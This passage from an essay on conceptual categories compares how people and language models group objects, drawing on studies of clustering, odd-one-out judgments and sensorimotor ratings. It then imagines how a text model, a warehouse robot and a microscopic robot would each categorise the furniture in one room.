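Shani and colleagues used this formula to compare people with more than 40 language models. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology studies of the 1970s, such as "chair" in the category "furniture", and sorted the models' internal representations of the words into the same number of clusters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, a typical model's clusters scored about 0.55 at best. Static word representations that predate modern language models did nearly as well, so much of the agreement may come from simple patterns in which words occur together.

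The models did worse at matching human judgments within categories. For most of them, the similarity between an item's word and its category's word correlated at less than 0.2 with people's typicality ratings.

Shani and colleagues also found that the models' clusters scored better on the formula than human categories did, and concluded that models compress more aggressively while people keep more nuance. Much of the gap in scores came from how the comparison was set up. The clustering method tries to minimise distortion, which the researchers measured within each model's own representations. Human categories were not formed to fit those representations, so they were almost certain to score worse.

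Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, had models choose the odd one out among three objects 4.7 million times. The objects came from a set of 1,854, which gives about 1.06 billion possible triplets. GPT-3.5 was given descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision was given pictures. The researchers already had the same number of judgments from people. They derived 66 dimensions from each set of choices and tested how well these could sort objects into 18 broad categories. The sorting was correct 87.1% of the time with the dimensions from people, 83.4% with GPT-3.5's and 78.3% with Gemini's, compared with about 10% by chance.

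Only people had dimensions for white, red, and tubular or rounded shapes. The models had narrower dimensions, such as vegetables, headwear and frozen treats, where people had broader ones such as food. This might mean that the models favour a lower level, but it could also be because Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each. Models that use fewer dimensions for colour and shape have more left for narrow kinds of thing.

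Both studies tested broad categories, using items that people had already given names like "chair" and "orange". They show that language models inherit much of the human taxonomy above the basic level, but leave open whether a model would have chosen the basic-level words itself. The match seems poorer below the basic level. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), people and text-only models listed examples of Italian basic-level categories, and the models' examples overlapped with people's by less than 25%.

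Language conveys some kinds of knowledge better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the 18 scales covered properties such as emotion, size and concreteness. The other 11 were the sense and movement scales that van Hoef and colleagues used to measure sensorimotor distance. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings differed more from a person's than two people's ratings differed from each other.

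| Scales | Comparisons with no reliable gap |
|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness and similar | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movements of body parts | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on the senses and movements came from GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text. Its gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales most closely related to sight. The two models also differ in other ways, so training on images may not explain all of the gains.

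These four models are old, but newer ones still differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on how often they associated each concept with sensorimotor, social and other kinds of experience. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people.

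So models can use the word "chair" much as people do. They seem to have learned the basic level without learning as well the movements that people share at that level, which is what we would expect if words alone can transmit the level. Blind people similarly learn a good deal about the visible world from language and inference. More human data can also narrow the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's own ratings.

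### Talking with people

An AI system that talks with people has one reason to use the human level regardless of its own body, senses or memory: people usually understand basic-level names fastest. For example, a listener understands "chair" more quickly than "furniture" or "kitchen chair".

The best word also depends on which other objects are present. If a room holds a chair, a table, a lamp and a sofa, someone who hears "bring me the furniture by the door" and cannot see the door has a one in four chance of guessing the right piece. "Chair" identifies the object, and "kitchen chair" is no more helpful. If the room holds three different chairs, "chair" leaves a one in three chance, so the extra word in "kitchen chair" helps. A system that always used the middle level would therefore communicate poorly. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* makes the similar point that chatbots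 should answer at the level of detail the user has in mind.

This gives a system reason to speak at the human level, though it could still plan with quite different categories. Translating between the two takes work. Suppose a robot sorts objects only by whether its gripper can lift them. If someone asks for a chair, that category isn't enough to find one, so the robot also has to learn to recognise chairs. *Natural Latents* argues that agents who attach words to natural latents can be sure that translation is possible in principle, though they still have to work out which words go with which latents.

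The reason lapses when no people are listening. Robots that only exchange messages with each other could use whatever categories suit their work.

### Three agents in one room

Imagine a room with four light dining chairs, a heavy armchair, a table, a potted fern and a sleeping cat.

A text-only language model receives the room only as a description. If a person wrote it, the words "chairs" and "cat" are already there, so the writer has chosen the level. If the description gave only measurements and materials, the model would probably still answer "chair", because its training text connects such shapes with that word. Its judgments about what one can do in the room may also reflect the human body, as when ChatGPT's answers about possible actions changed near human body size.

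A warehouse robot has wheels, a lifting fork and an arm that can carry 10 kg. If a dining chair and the fern each weigh about 5 kg, it can lift them with the arm, while the armchair and table need the fork. This puts the two chairs in different groups. When the robot fills an order, it needs the exact product, since a customer who bought one model of dining chair does not want another. It therefore needs some groups that cut across the human taxonomy and others well below the basic level. It has little need for *chair* until someone asks it for one.

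To a robot a tenth of a millimetre long, a chair one metre tall is 10,000 times its own length, as a 17-kilometre object would be to a person. The robot has 10,000 times as much surface for its weight as a machine of the same shape one metre long, so it might cling to the underside of a seat as easily as it stands on top. It would have no particular use for a level surface at a certain height. Patches a millimetre apart are alike because both are varnished wood, or both wool, and the wood of the chair may be the same as the wood of the table. The features that neighbouring parts of the world share depend on how far apart the observer's parts are. To find the cluster *chair*, the robot would have to map the furniture in patches of its own size, a hundred million for every square metre of surface.

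| Agent | Groups it has its own reason to form | When it would need "chair" |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Those in its training text | Whenever it writes for people |
| Warehouse robot | Arm loads, fork loads, exact products | When a person asks for one |
| Microscopic robot | Varnished wood, wool, leaf, soil | When it tells a person where it is |

The cat is warm and moves by itself. The warehouse robot must allow for this, and the microscopic robot could feel it through the fur, so both would have reason to treat the cat differently from everything else in the room. But neither would have reason to separate the category *cat* from *animal* until another kind of animal, such as a dog, came in.
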